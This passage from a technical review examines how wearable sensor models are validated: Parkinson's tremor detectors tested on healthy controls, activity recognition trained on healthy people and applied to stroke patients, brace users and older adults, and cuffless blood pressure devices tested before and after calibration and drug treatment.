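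Habets and colleagues also trained a separate model for each patient on about 70 minutes of that patient's own data. The average AUROC was 0.70, the same as for models trained on roughly 28 hours of data from the 19 other patients. But the personal models were less reliable, with some scoring above 0.9 and others below chance. They beat chance significantly in 13 patients, compared with 17 for the group models. Their scores may also be too high, because the training and test minutes came from the same two hours. If a patient cooked before the dose and watched television after it, a personal model could learn to distinguish those activities instead of detecting the medication's effect.

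Sieberts, Borzymowski and colleagues (2023), in *Developing better digital health measures of Parkinson’s disease using free living data*, had 42 teams compete to predict patients' own symptom reports using smartwatch data. Some of the data came from the larger project that included Lonini and colleagues' study. The training and test data came from the same people, so teams could build either personal models or one model for everyone. Personal models came first for predicting medication state and tied for first for tremor. A single model that included patients' clinical scores came first for dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that levodopa can cause.

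Even the winners reduced the error by only 7% to 9% compared with predicting the patient's own average. Four of 19 patients accounted for most of the improvement in tremor prediction. Still, the results suggest that repeated recordings of a person can be useful if the model will be used on that person. Lonini and colleagues tested a different case, in which the extra sessions came from other patients.

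### Controls as a test for false alarms

Researchers can use recordings of healthy people to measure how often a detector of Parkinson's tremor raises false alarms, though these recordings contain no examples of the tremor itself. Because healthy people don't have the symptom, every detection is wrong and no expert needs to label the data, so researchers can test a detector on weeks of recordings from ordinary life. In freezing detection, trials without any freezing serve a similar purpose. The method suits tremor and dyskinesia better than slowness, since healthy people often move slowly too.

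In *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on wrist recordings from 24 patients and 24 controls in Parkinson@Home. Only eight of the patients had tremor during the recordings, so the other patients and all the controls contributed only examples of movement without tremor. The table shows how often the detector found tremor when the video showed none, in people left out of its training.

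| Group | People | Tremor-free time flagged as tremor |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24 | 1% |
| Patients without tremor | 16 | 4% |
| Patients with tremor | 8 | 9% |

A developer who tested the detector only on controls would have greatly underestimated its false-alarm rate in patients with tremor. Suppose a patient has tremor 10% of the time and the detector catches 61% of it, as it did on average in this study. Then 87% of its detections would be correct at the controls' false-alarm rate, but only 43% would be correct at the rate for patients with tremor.

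The gap remained after the team adjusted for time spent sitting, standing, walking and changing posture, so differences in these activities do not explain it. Timmermans and colleagues suggest that the people labeling the videos missed some subtle tremor. If so, some of the "false" alarms were correct, and the actual false-alarm rate in patients is lower than reported. This uncertainty mostly does not apply to controls, although one of them had a visible tremor while holding a spoon. Other false alarms in controls came from brushing teeth, stirring tea, washing dishes and typing.

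Testing a detector on controls cannot measure how much tremor it misses, because a detector that never reported tremor would make no errors on them. The 61% figure came from only eight patients and varied widely among them.

#### A baseline for weeks at home

The team then applied the detector to a different watch, worn at home by 517 patients and 50 controls. They calculated the share of each person's inactive time over a week that the detector flagged as tremor. This share was at most 3.5% in 90% of controls, so the team used 3.5% as a cut-off and measured tremor strength only in the 207 patients above it. With so few controls, the cut-off depends heavily on the five or so who had the most false alarms.

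Clinicians saw no resting tremor in the watch arm of 351 patients, but the detector flagged more tremor in this group than in controls. The difference was no longer significant when the team excluded patients who had resting tremor in the leg on the same side or tremor when holding the arm out. The detector therefore probably picked up some real tremor that the short examination missed.

#### Apple's smartwatch study

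Apple tested more controls in its 2021 study of MM4PD, software that detects tremor and dyskinesia with an Apple Watch. The US Food and Drug Administration summarizes the results in a clearance document, FDA (2026). The study included 343 patients and 171 older people without Parkinson's, whom Apple followed for up to a year. In 43,300 hours of recordings from these controls, the median false-alarm rate was 0.25% for tremor and 2.0% for dyskinesia. Over 11 hours of wear, that is less than two minutes of false tremor and about 13 minutes of false dyskinesia.

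A detector with a low overall false-alarm rate can still make frequent errors during particular activities. Reuters Health's *Smartwatch sensors promising for remote monitoring of Parkinson’s* (2021) reports an 8% false-alarm rate for tremor while younger healthy people brushed their teeth. In a comment on Alzforum's *New Smartwatch Utility Tracks Parkinson’s Symptoms*, Jason Hassenstab of Washington University called the false-alarm rates for dyskinesia "unacceptably high" for playing an instrument, cycling and riding a bus. Two people with the same detector could therefore get quite different numbers of false alarms, depending on their activities.

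For dyskinesia, the false-alarm rate in controls did predict the rate in patients well. In 47 patients without reported dyskinesia, whose data Apple had held out for testing, the software detected it 2.0% of the time on average. In ten patients known to have dyskinesia, the figure was 5.9%. If their false-alarm rate was also about 2%, roughly a third of those detections were wrong. However, Apple also used the controls to design the dyskinesia algorithm, so the controls' rate may be slightly too low.

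New products still depend on the 2021 results. In June 2026, the FDA cleared an app from the Swedish company Nordic Kinetics that uses MM4PD unchanged. The company ran no clinical trial of its own and relied on Apple's study, as the makers of two earlier products had done. The false-alarm rates for all three products therefore come from the same 171 controls, in a study funded by Apple and written mostly by its current or former employees.

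## Recognising activity in people who walk differently

Healthy people cannot provide examples of tremor or freezing, but they do walk, sit, stand and climb stairs. Activity recognition models use motion sensor data to identify which of these a person is doing, so they offer a fairer test of whether healthy people can replace patients in training. In three experiments from 2012 to 2017, models trained on healthy people scored 8 to 22 points lower on patients than models trained on other patients. In one of these experiments, which graded patients by walking speed, the slowest walkers had by far the most errors. Newer models that are first trained on very large general samples do better, but few studies have tested them on very slow walkers.

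### Phones in patients' pockets

Albert, Toledo and colleagues (2012), in *Using Mobile Phones for Activity Recognition in Parkinson’s Patients*, asked 18 healthy people and eight patients on their usual medication to carry a phone in a front pocket. The participants walked, stood, sat, held the phone with their arms bent, and left it on a table. The team trained two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, to identify each of these five situations from ten-second clips.

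| Trained on | Tested on | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Patients | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Other patients | Patients | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Other healthy people | Healthy people | 86.0% | 85.2% |

Models trained on patients scored 12 to 15 points higher than models trained on healthy people, even though they learned from only seven patients at a time, compared with 18 healthy people. A shortage of healthy volunteers is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Albert and colleagues also report 92.2% for patients, but in that test, clips from the same person could appear in both the training and test data.

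The support vector machine trained on healthy people recognized 60% of the patients' walking clips, compared with 83% for the one trained on patients. The model trained on healthy people labeled about three quarters of the walking clips it missed as sitting or standing.

Parkinson's disease cannot explain all of the loss. A phone on a table gives the same signal whoever owns it, yet the model trained on healthy people recognised this situation in only 61% of the patients' clips of it, compared with 96% of healthy people's. There were few such clips, but some other difference between the two sets of recordings must have played a part. The patients were also about twice as old as the controls on average (67 against 33), so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of age.

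### Errors that grow with severity

O'Brien, Shawen and colleagues (2017), in *Activity Recognition for Persons With Stroke Using Mobile Phone Technology*, studied 30 people who had had a stroke and 15 healthy people. Participants wore a phone in a pouch at the waist and used an app to label when they were sitting, lying, standing, walking and climbing stairs (up and down). A model trained on the healthy participants had a balanced accuracy of 53% on the stroke patients, compared with 75% for a model trained on other stroke patients. A model trained on healthy people and tested on other healthy people reached 73%, so the patients' activities were no harder to recognise when the model was trained on other patients.

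The team then grouped the patients by comfortable walking speed. The last two columns of the table show how often each model labeled walking or stair climbing as sitting, lying or standing.

| Gait impairment | Walking speed | Patients | Healthy-trained | Stroke-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Above 0.8 m/s | 8 | 10.2% | 2.4% |
| Moderate | 0.4 to 0.8 m/s | 13 | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| Severe | Below 0.4 m/s | 9 | 51.0% | 6.9% |

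The healthy-trained model rarely made the opposite mistake, labeling about 1% or less of stationary clips as movement. It therefore makes patients look less active than they are, and the bias shrinks as they recover. Suppose a patient walks for an hour a day throughout rehabilitation while their impairment improves from severe to mild. The healthy-trained model would record about 29 minutes a day at first and 54 minutes later. A therapist would see activity nearly double when it had not changed. The stroke-trained model would record 56 and 59 minutes.

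The overall gap between 53% and 75% has several possible causes besides the stroke. The controls were 31 years old on average and the patients 61. The controls recorded themselves in their own time over two weeks, whereas the patients did two of their three sessions in a laboratory. Stationary activities made up 83% of the controls' clips and 54% of the patients', which may have biased the model trained on the controls toward predicting "stationary" in doubtful cases, even though the algorithm rebalanced the classes.

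The increase with severity is harder to dismiss, because all the patients followed the same protocol and were tested with the same model. Recruiting more healthy people would probably not have helped much. When O'Brien and colleagues varied the number of healthy people in the training data but kept the amount of data constant, performance stopped improving at about 12 people, regardless of how severely affected the tested patients were.

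Moving from the laboratory to the home hurt performance by a comparable amount in a smaller test with six of the patients. Models trained on a patient's own laboratory recordings labeled 40% of that patient's movement at home as stationary, compared with 4% for models trained on the patient's other home recordings. For models trained on the other five patients, the figures were 12% with laboratory recordings and 3% with home recordings. Training on several people seems to have reduced the effect of the change of place, though six patients are too few to be sure.

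### Why slow steps are mistaken for standing

An invented example shows how these errors arise. Suppose a model uses a single feature, how strongly acceleration varies within a clip. Healthy people score 0.01 to 0.03 when they stand and 0.20 to 0.35 when they walk. Any boundary between 0.03 and 0.20 separates the two perfectly, so the healthy data don't favour one boundary over another. Assume the algorithm picks the midpoint, 0.115.

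Three stroke patients now walk, and their scores are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06. These fall inside the gap because the patients step more slowly and gently than the healthy people.

| Training data | Boundary | Mild patient (0.14) | Moderate patient (0.10) | Severe patient (0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 0.115 | Walking | Standing | Standing |
| Healthy people and mild patients | 0.085 | Walking | Walking | Standing |
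| Healthy people and patients of all severities | 0.045 | Walking | Walking | Walking |

All three boundaries make no errors on healthy people, so a developer who tested only on healthy volunteers could not tell that the first would fail on moderate and severe patients. Moving the boundary to 0.045 does not reduce accuracy for the milder patients. This fits the stroke results, where training on mixed severities reduced errors at every level.

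In this example, adding only severe patients would give the same boundary as adding everyone. Real models use many features, and patients differ in more than the force of their steps. If one leg is weak, for instance, the signal may repeat every two steps instead of every step. A mixed group is then the safer choice, because it covers more of these patterns. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a balanced mix of severities, but they give no figures for models trained on a single severity level, so their results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the mix. (Other researchers use a healthy-trained model's uncertainty about a patient's movements as a measure of impairment.)

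Models trained on patients can still confuse walking speeds. In *Machine learning algorithms for activity recognition in ambulant children and adolescents*, Ahmadi, O'Neil and colleagues (2018) trained and tested models on 22 young people with cerebral palsy. The models labelled 21% to 40% of comfortable walking as brisk walking. Participants chose their own speeds, so one child's brisk walk may have been slower than another's comfortable one. When the team merged the two speeds into one class, the models recognised 90% to 97% of walking.

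### Training on an old leg brace and testing on a new one

New equipment can also change a person's gait. In *Activity Recognition in Individuals Walking With Assistive Devices*, Lonini, Gupta and colleagues (2017) recorded 11 people who needed a brace from thigh to foot on one leg, most of them because of polio. The patients did the same activities in a conventional brace and later in a computer-controlled one that adjusts the knee's resistance. Eleven controls of similar age did the activities without a brace. Everyone wore an accelerometer at the waist.

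The team always tested the models on patients wearing the new brace. No model in the table was trained on data from the patient it was tested on.

| Trained on | Median balanced accuracy | Walking recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 53% | 27% |
| Other patients in the old brace | 55% | 79% |
| Other patients in the new brace | 61% | 92% |

The model trained on healthy people missed nearly three quarters of all walking, the activity that matters most for judging a brace. Its balanced accuracy was still almost the same as that of the model trained on patients in the old brace, because balanced accuracy gives walking only a fifth of the weight. The healthy-trained model also recognized 53% of stair-climbing clips, more than any other model, which raised its score.

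That success is mostly misleading, because the model trained on healthy people labeled most of the walking it missed as climbing stairs. If at least half of the missed walking clips were labeled this way, at most about one in six of its "climbing" labels was correct.

The models tended to misclassify the stroke patients' walking as standing and the brace users' walking as climbing stairs. The second error may have occurred because healthy people step more slowly on stairs than on level ground, so a slow, braced step most closely resembled a healthy step on a staircase. The phones in the stroke study also had a barometer, which detects changes in height and made confusion between walking and stairs less common. The brace study had no such sensor.

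The comparison between braces resembles a cross-state test of a drug, since the same group of patients appears in both conditions. Training on the old brace lowered balanced accuracy by 6 points and walking recognition by 12 points. Even models trained on a patient's own recordings in the old brace were unreliable for the new one. Their median was 66%, not significantly better than the 61% for models trained on other patients in the new brace, and the middle half of patients ranged from 47% to 72%. Models trained on a patient's own recordings in the new brace reached 76%.

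Training on one other patient in the new brace worked as well as training on all 11 healthy people. The healthy people were similar in age to the patients, so this result is better evidence than the Parkinson's and stroke experiments that the way people walk causes much of the loss. However, all three experiments came from overlapping teams at one rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, so they are not fully independent.

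### A pilot study with four amputees

Jamieson, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Human Activity Recognition of Individuals with Lower Limb Amputation in Free-Living Conditions*, found that models were almost as accurate on amputees when trained on people with an unimpaired gait as when trained on other amputees. Eight unimpaired people and four amputees walked near their homes with an accelerometer on the thigh, and the models were used to distinguish walking on flat ground, uphill, downhill, upstairs and downstairs. On the amputees, the better type of model was 54.6% accurate when trained on the eight unimpaired people and 56.7% when trained on the other three amputees. For one of the four amputees, accuracy was higher with the unimpaired training data.

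The team concluded that data from people with an unimpaired gait cannot reliably train a model for amputees, but by the same standard, data from amputees cannot either. Flat walking made up about 70% of all the clips, so a model that always predicted "flat" would probably have beaten both. The amputees also walked on more varied terrain than the other participants, and the terrain differed from one amputee to the next. The study is too small and its models too weak to show whether data from people with an unimpaired gait can train a model for amputees.

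The 75% in the stroke study came from training on patients at all three levels of severity, although Jamieson and colleagues also describe it as the result of training on mildly impaired patients. The figure is therefore no evidence that training on mildly impaired patients alone is enough.

### Models that start from a large general sample

Early models were trained entirely on data from a few dozen people. Many current models begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns general patterns of movement from recordings without activity labels. For example, researchers alter a signal and train the network to identify the alteration. The network then needs only a small labeled dataset for fine-tuning. Researchers often start with a network pretrained on data from the UK Biobank, a health study in which more than 100,000 adults wore a wrist accelerometer for a week.

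Pretraining on so many people does not remove the need for suitable labeled data. Brand, Kluge and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of wrist-worn daily living accelerometer data improves the automated detection*, compared two walking detectors built on the UK Biobank network. One was fine-tuned on 39 healthy adults with an average age of 38. The team's own detector, ElderNet, was further pretrained on 950 older adults, then fine-tuned on a mix of healthy older adults and patients. The table shows the average F1 score during daily activities.

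| Group tested | Fine-tuned on healthy adults | ElderNet |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Heart failure | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Hip fracture | 0.56 | 0.82 |

ElderNet leads by 11 points in healthy older adults and by no more than that in three of the four patient groups, so illness is not the main reason for its lead. ElderNet had the advantage of being fine-tuned on other participants in the same study, with the same devices and reference system, which would help it in every group.

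Hip fracture is the exception, with a gap of 26 points. These patients were the slowest walkers in the study, and over a third of the full group used a walking aid, which can keep the wrist still. Walking aids cannot fully explain the gap, since they were about as common in the heart failure group. There were about 20 test participants, so each row is based on around four people.

Recognition performance fell by only 3 points in Parkinson's patients. *Quantifying arm swing in Parkinson's disease* likewise reports that the disease did not make a fairly simple wrist detector any worse at recognizing walking.

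#### Older adults

In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of network, without pretraining, on wrist recordings from 14 younger and 13 older adults. F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.82 for the younger group and 0.34 to 0.57 for the older one. Each model was trained and tested on the same age group, so training on younger people does not explain the gap. The older adults' recordings were harder to classify. They came from a week of ordinary life, while the younger adults followed a script.

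The team also trained the networks on a third dataset, recorded from students in a laboratory, so we can estimate how much performance drops with the wrong training data. The table shows results for the network with the smallest gap between the age groups, averaged over the four activities that all the datasets share.

| Trained on | Younger adults, average F1 | Older adults, average F1 | Younger adults, walking only | Older adults, walking only |
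|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group as the test | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Students | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Loss | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

On average, switching to student data reduced recognition performance only slightly more for older adults than for younger ones, but the difference was much larger for walking. Age may not be the only cause, because the walking label covered different behavior in the two groups. Almost all of the younger group's walking was leisure walking, whereas the older adults' walking included shopping and walking the dog.

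Pretraining on the UK Biobank raised the older adults' F1 from 0.34 to 0.70 with matched training and from 0.38 to 0.65 with student training, compared with a simple network on raw signals. The gap between the age groups shrank from 41 to 12 points and from 32 to 19, respectively. Pretraining helped older adults significantly more than younger ones only when the rest of the training was matched. Khayami and colleagues suggest that the improvement comes from the Biobank's range of ages, since 45% of its participants were 65 or older. Testing this would require a network pretrained on an equally large sample of young people, which they did not have.

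### Very slow walkers today

No recent study covered here reports how a pretrained model fine-tuned only on healthy people performs below 0.4 m/s, the speed at which the 2017 stroke model missed half of all movement. The closest evidence comes from a multiple sclerosis study by the drug company Roche, *Human Activity Recognition from Smartphone Sensor Data for Clinical Trials* (2025), in which Russo, Klimas and colleagues fine-tuned the UK Biobank network to distinguish walking from other activities. Overall accuracy was above 98% whether they fine-tuned it on healthy people alone or on healthy people and patients.

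This is a much better result for training on healthy people than any of the early ones, but the task was also easier. In the patients' data, the model only had to distinguish walking from standing still during a series of balance tests. The paper also does not break down the healthy-only result by level of disability, and a high overall accuracy can hide large errors in one group. In the main comparison, the pretrained network was 99.3% accurate overall but had a false-positive rate of 30% in the most disabled patients. It typically mislabeled standing as walking, the reverse of the stroke model's typical error. Russo and colleagues suggest that some of these patients took steps to keep their balance, in which case some of the labels counted as errors were correct.

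Roche's own model recognized a slightly smaller share of walking in the most disabled group (93.8%) than in healthy people (99.5%), even though its training data included patients. The most disabled group took an average of 12.9 seconds to walk 25 feet as fast as they safely could, or about 0.6 m/s, so most of them were probably faster than the stroke study's severe group.

#### Where the sensor sits

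The position of the sensor can cause part of the apparent difference between patients and healthy people. Ruder, Di Bacco and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting a ResNet + BiLSTM Deep Learning Model with Clinical Mobility Data*, tested a model on six patients awaiting joint replacement for osteoarthritis. Its accuracy was 84% when they trained it on six healthy people from a public dataset, who wore the sensor at the ankle. Adding ten healthy people who wore it just below the knee, as the patients did, raised accuracy to 95%. Adding 26 patients raised it only to 97%.

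Data from healthy people thus accounted for 11 of the 13 points gained, probably in large part because their sensors were in the right place. But the patients' test clips contained only walking and standing, so patient data could add little to the score. Ruder and colleagues report results by walking speed only for the final model, so it is unclear whether the model needed training data from other patients to recognise the slowest patients' activity.

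The final model recognized 96% of the walking by a patient who moved at 0.30 m/s and 89% by another who moved at 0.75 m/s. A conventional rule-based method recognized 38% and 72%. That method requires the leg to rotate fast enough and the signal to have a regular rhythm, so fixed thresholds can miss slow walking even when they weren't learned from healthy people's data. During about a week at home, the model detected an average of 25,279 strides per patient, and the rule-based method detected 14,826. The home data had no labels, so some of the additional strides may be false detections.

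#### Measuring speed as well as detecting walking

*Continuous assessment of daily-living gait* (Brand, Buchman and colleagues, 2026) extended ElderNet to estimate walking speed and tested it on 18 people. When fine-tuned on data that included patients, the model was not notably worse at measuring slow walking. The average error was 7.5 cm/s in hip fracture patients, the slowest group, and 10.5 cm/s in healthy older adults, which was 13% and 11% of their walking speed.

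The largest error, 12 cm/s or 17%, was in people with multiple sclerosis. They were much younger than the other groups, with an average age of 46, and the additional pretraining had used only older adults. Their age alone does not fully explain the error, because the error in a separate group of healthy young adults was only 8%. There were about three test participants per diagnosis, so one unusual person could account for the difference.

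Larger validation studies don't necessarily cover slow walkers better. *An Algorithm to Classify Real-World Ambulatory Status From a Wearable Device* used wrist data from 75 people with a reference device and 1,691 who reported their own walking. The AUROC was 0.938, with no significant differences between demographic subgroups. But people who walk very slowly are a small minority of most demographic groups, so a detector could miss much of their walking with little effect on any subgroup's average.

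## Cuffless blood pressure before and after drug treatment

A cuffless blood pressure monitor, such as a wristband or ring, outputs a number rather than choosing among a few classes as activity recognition models do. Treatment for hypertension (high blood pressure) is meant to lower that number, so training data from the right patients can still lack the pressures they have after treatment. A monitor that users regularly calibrate with an ordinary cuff can also look accurate without tracking pressure at all. Only a test during which pressure changes can reveal this, and tests that use drugs to change it are rare and very small.

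### From pulse to pressure

A cuff squeezes the arm and measures pressure directly. A cuffless device estimates pressure from another signal, usually the pulse. Some devices use how fast the pulse travels along an artery, and others use the shape of the pulse wave.

Hongyo, Hirayama and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, give the physics behind one Japanese wristband. The pulse travels faster along a stiff artery than a soft one, and higher pressure makes an artery stiffer:

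v = √(Eh / 2rρ), where E = E₀e^(αP)

Here v is the speed of the pulse, r the artery's radius, h the thickness of its wall, ρ the density of blood and P the pressure. E is the stiffness of the wall, E₀ its baseline stiffness and α a constant estimated from data. Solving for pressure gives:

P = (1/α) × ln(2rρv² / E₀h)

A device that measures only v still needs the other quantities, which differ from person to person. To calibrate for these differences, the user takes a cuff reading while wearing the device, and the software adjusts its formula until its estimate matches the reading. Alysis-001 doesn't use a cuff, and instead accounts for differences between people using age, height, weight and features of the pulse wave.

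Many blood pressure drugs relax the arteries, which can make an old calibration wrong. Suppose α is 0.017 per mmHg and a drug lowers E₀ by 10%. The pulse then travels more slowly, and a device that still uses the old E₀ reports a pressure about 6 mmHg too low (ln 0.9 / 0.017 = −6.2). If the true pressure fell by 10 mmHg, the device would report a fall of 16 mmHg. This is a link shift, because the same pulse speed now corresponds to a different pressure. The British and Irish Hypertension Society's briefing *Validation of Cuffless Blood Pressure (BP) Devices* (2025) lists blood pressure drugs among the things that can affect the optical signal independently of pressure.

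Heart rate can also cause errors. If a model has learned that a fast pulse goes with high blood pressure, a beta-blocker that slows the heart will lower the model's estimate whether or not pressure has fallen. The same model might miss the effect of a drug that lowers pressure without slowing the heart.

### A monitor that repeats its calibration

A hypothetical device ignores the pulse and always displays the last cuff reading. Five patients calibrate it before starting treatment. The table gives systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading) in mmHg.

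| Patient | Device, always | True pressure next day | Error next day | True pressure after treatment | Error after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 150 | −2 | 138 | +10 |
| B | 154 | 151 | +3 | 146 | +8 |
| C | 160 | 162 | −2 | 143 | +17 |
| D | 166 | 163 | +3 | 152 | +14 |
| E | 172 | 174 | −2 | 151 | +21 |
| Average | 160 | 160 | 0 | 146 | +14 |

The next day, the device has an average error of zero and a correlation of 0.96 with true pressure. After treatment, it misses the entire 14-point fall, and a doctor who relied on it might add an unnecessary second drug. Its correlation with true pressure is still 0.87, because the patients who had the highest pressures before treatment mostly still do. A high correlation across patients is therefore weak evidence that a device can track changes in one patient over time.

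Recalibrating after treatment would hide the failure. The device would display about 146 and seem to have detected the fall in pressure, even though all the information came from the cuff. A fair test has to measure patients before and after treatment without recalibrating the device in between.

Real devices do respond to the pulse, but a model can behave partly like the invented device if it relies heavily on the calibration value or on age, height and weight, which barely change when a patient starts a drug. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* warns that most validation takes place immediately after calibration in static, controlled settings, where the invented device looks best.

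### Tests that change the pressure

The *European Society of Hypertension recommendations for the validation of cuffless blood pressure* (2023) address this problem directly. They cover devices that take readings at intervals, and define six tests:

- The static test checks absolute accuracy.
- The device position test checks whether raising or lowering the sensor disturbs the reading.
- The treatment test checks whether the device follows a fall in pressure caused by treatment.
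- The awake/asleep test checks whether it follows the change between day and night.
- The exercise test checks whether it follows a rise.
- The recalibration test checks how long a cuff calibration stays valid.

Which of the six tests apply to a device depends on whether it needs individual calibration, whether it measures automatically and whether it works in more than one position. For automatic wearables that need individual calibration, the awake/asleep test comes first, and the society recommends the other tests only for devices that pass it.

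Hongyo and colleagues give the criteria for that first test. Researchers calculate each person's fall in blood pressure from day to night, once from the device and once from a standard 24-hour cuff monitor. The two falls may differ by at most 5 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg, and must have a correlation of at least 0.70. The correlation matters because the other two limits are easy to meet when pressure changes little. If pressure fell by only 4 mmHg on average, and by similar amounts in everyone, the invented device would meet both limits but fail the correlation requirement, because it shows the same change, zero, for every person.

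Passing the awake/asleep test is not good evidence that a device can track a drug's effect on blood pressure. At night people lie down, keep still and their hearts slow, all of which a wristband can detect. A model could predict part of the nightly fall in blood pressure from these signs alone, but they would help little with a patient who is measured in the same chair before and after a month of tablets.

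#### The FDA's draft

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed its own tests in a non-binding draft, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*. A static test takes place soon after calibration. A stability test repeats the measurement over the period the maker says a calibration lasts, so a device labeled for 28 days would be tested on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28. A change test applies to any device that relies on a known starting pressure or on personal details such as age.

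In the change test, at least 30% of readings should be above the calibration value and at least 30% below it, by 15 mmHg or more for systolic pressure and 10 mmHg or more for diastolic (the lower number). The mean error must be within 5 mmHg and the standard deviation below 8 mmHg. The FDA wants at least 85 participants and does not allow makers to pool the results of different tests.

A device that only repeated its calibration value would fail the systolic test. Suppose 30% of true readings are exactly 15 above that value, 30% are exactly 15 below and the rest match it. The errors average zero, but their standard deviation is √(0.6 × 15²), or 11.6. The diastolic test is less strict, and the changes it requires are barely large enough to expose such a device. With the same proportions and changes of exactly 10, the standard deviation is 7.7, just under the limit. Real changes would vary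 and many would exceed the minimum, so the device would probably fail here too. The draft also has a second criterion, which ties the permitted standard deviation to the mean error.

The draft does not require a drug to cause the change. It treats people on vasoactive drugs, which tighten or relax blood vessels, as a special population, and typically recommends at least 85 more participants from any such group that will use the device. But if these participants calibrate the device while already taking their medication, they are calibrated and tested in the same medication state, which corresponds to matched training. A patient who calibrates the device and later starts a drug is in the cross-state situation.

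#### An international standard in preparation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 81060-7, a standard for cuffless devices that measure blood pressure at intervals. The American Heart Association predicted that the standard would probably leave out clinical uses such as measuring the response to drug treatment. Alpert, Sola and Friedman did not dispute this in their February 2026 reply, *Letter to the Editor*. They wrote that the standard should follow the same principles as ISO's earlier ones, which rely on controlled laboratory studies, and argued that four decades of safe use support that approach. However, that record comes largely from cuff devices, which take a new measurement each time and can't simply repeat an old value.

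ISO's *Non-invasive sphygmomanometers* (2026) covers devices with and without calibration, all patient populations and all conditions of use. A ballot on the latest committee draft opened on August 19, 2026, so the details could still change.

### Results from real devices

In November 2025, the British and Irish Hypertension Society (BIHS) wrote that nobody had yet completed the European protocols for any cuffless device, and that many manufacturers consider them impractical. Researchers have run some of the tests separately. The Dutch study *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations* used the recalibration, position and awake/asleep tests, but not the treatment test, on a wristband calibrated with a cuff.

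Hongyo and colleagues ran the awake/asleep test on Alysis-001. They enrolled 92 patients with hypertension and analyzed 78, all on medication. The device met all three criteria for both systolic and diastolic pressure, whether the team used only readings taken with the arm still or added those taken during light activity. This is useful evidence that a cuffless device can work in medicated patients. But their regimens were stable, so the study does not show what happens when a patient starts a drug or changes the dose.

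In *Continual Versus Occasional Blood Pressure (COOL-BP) in Remote Hypertension Management*, Unlu, Cannon and colleagues (2025) compared readings before and after changes in medication. Their patients had uncontrolled hypertension and were in a remote treatment program in Massachusetts. The patients wore a bracelet from the Swiss company Aktiia, which users recalibrate once a month, and also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. After each medication change, the team waited at least seven days for the drug to take effect and allowed no recalibration during the wait.

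Only five patients, with eight medication changes between them, had enough readings from both devices. The team counted the devices as agreeing if their readings both rose, both fell or both stayed within 4 mmHg of the earlier average. They agreed in seven of the eight cases (87.5% concordance).

That figure overstates how well the bracelet detected changes in blood pressure. In four of the seven matching cases, neither device showed a change of more than 4 mmHg, so a bracelet that only repeated its calibration reading would also have agreed with the cuff. The cuff showed a fall in the other four cases, and the bracelet detected three of them. Concordance also ignores the size of a change, so a fall of 5 mmHg on the bracelet would match a fall of 20 mmHg on the cuff. Three of the researchers worked for Aktiia, and Unlu and colleagues cite an earlier report on three people in which cuffless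 devices failed to track the fall in blood pressure after a medication change. Eight patients are too few to settle whether the bracelet can track the effect of drug treatment.

In ordinary use, the bracelet's weekly systolic average among 25 patients was 4.9 mmHg higher than the cuff's, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since the devices measured at different times and the bracelet also took readings in different body positions.

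The scientific statement *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Caiani, 2026) advises against using these devices for clinical decisions because their accuracy has not been validated enough. Consumers may still see more of them. The FDA may now treat some sensors that estimate blood pressure as general wellness products if their output is solely for wellness, according to RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*.

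### The range of pressures as a form of diversity

A model can't easily learn to recognize a pressure that is missing from its training data, and some models can't even output one. A random forest that predicts a number averages training values, so if nobody in the training data had a systolic pressure above 150 mmHg, it will never predict 160. A neural network can predict values beyond its training range, but the training data can't be used to check whether those predictions are correct. The range of blood pressures in the training data is therefore a form of diversity separate from the variety of ages or diagnoses.

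*A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring with eight electrodes that pass a small current through the finger and detect changes in resistance as blood flows through the arteries. The team recorded 96 healthy people, with an average age of 28, at rest and during two maneuvers that change blood pressure. In the Valsalva maneuver, people try to breathe out against a closed airway, and in the cold pressor test, they are exposed to cold. The team set aside five people at random and used the other 91 to develop the models.

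One of the best models had an average systolic error of 4.7 mmHg on new recordings from people already in its training data. All 20 versions of the models did worse on the five new people. To find out why, the team calculated a "label gap" between the pressures in the training data and those in the test data.

The label gap is a Wasserstein-1 distance. For two equally large sets of readings, it is the average absolute difference between readings paired in order after each set is sorted from lowest to highest. If the training pressures are 110, 120 and 130 mmHg and the test pressures are 120, 130 and 140 mmHg, the gap is 10 mmHg. If the test pressures are instead 100, 120 and 140 mmHg, their average matches the training average, but the gap is 6.7 mmHg because they are more spread out.

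The blood pressure gap between the five new people and the training data was about 2.6 times the typical gap between training and test data from the same 91 people. Ha and colleagues conclude that the new people's pressures fell outside the training distribution. But the comparison almost guarantees a ratio above 1, because different recordings from the same people have similar pressures, while any five people will differ somewhat from a group of 91. The main text does not give the gap in mmHg, so it could still be small. Repeating the calculation for many random groups of five would show whether these five were unusual.

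#### Error and label gap in personal models

The team found the link between the gap and the error in a separate analysis, in which they trained and tested each model on one person. With 91 people, they could check whether the error was larger for people whose training and test pressures differed more.

| Model type | Relation between error and label gap |
|---|---|
| Linear regression and a simple neural network | Correlation of 0.44 to 0.61 |
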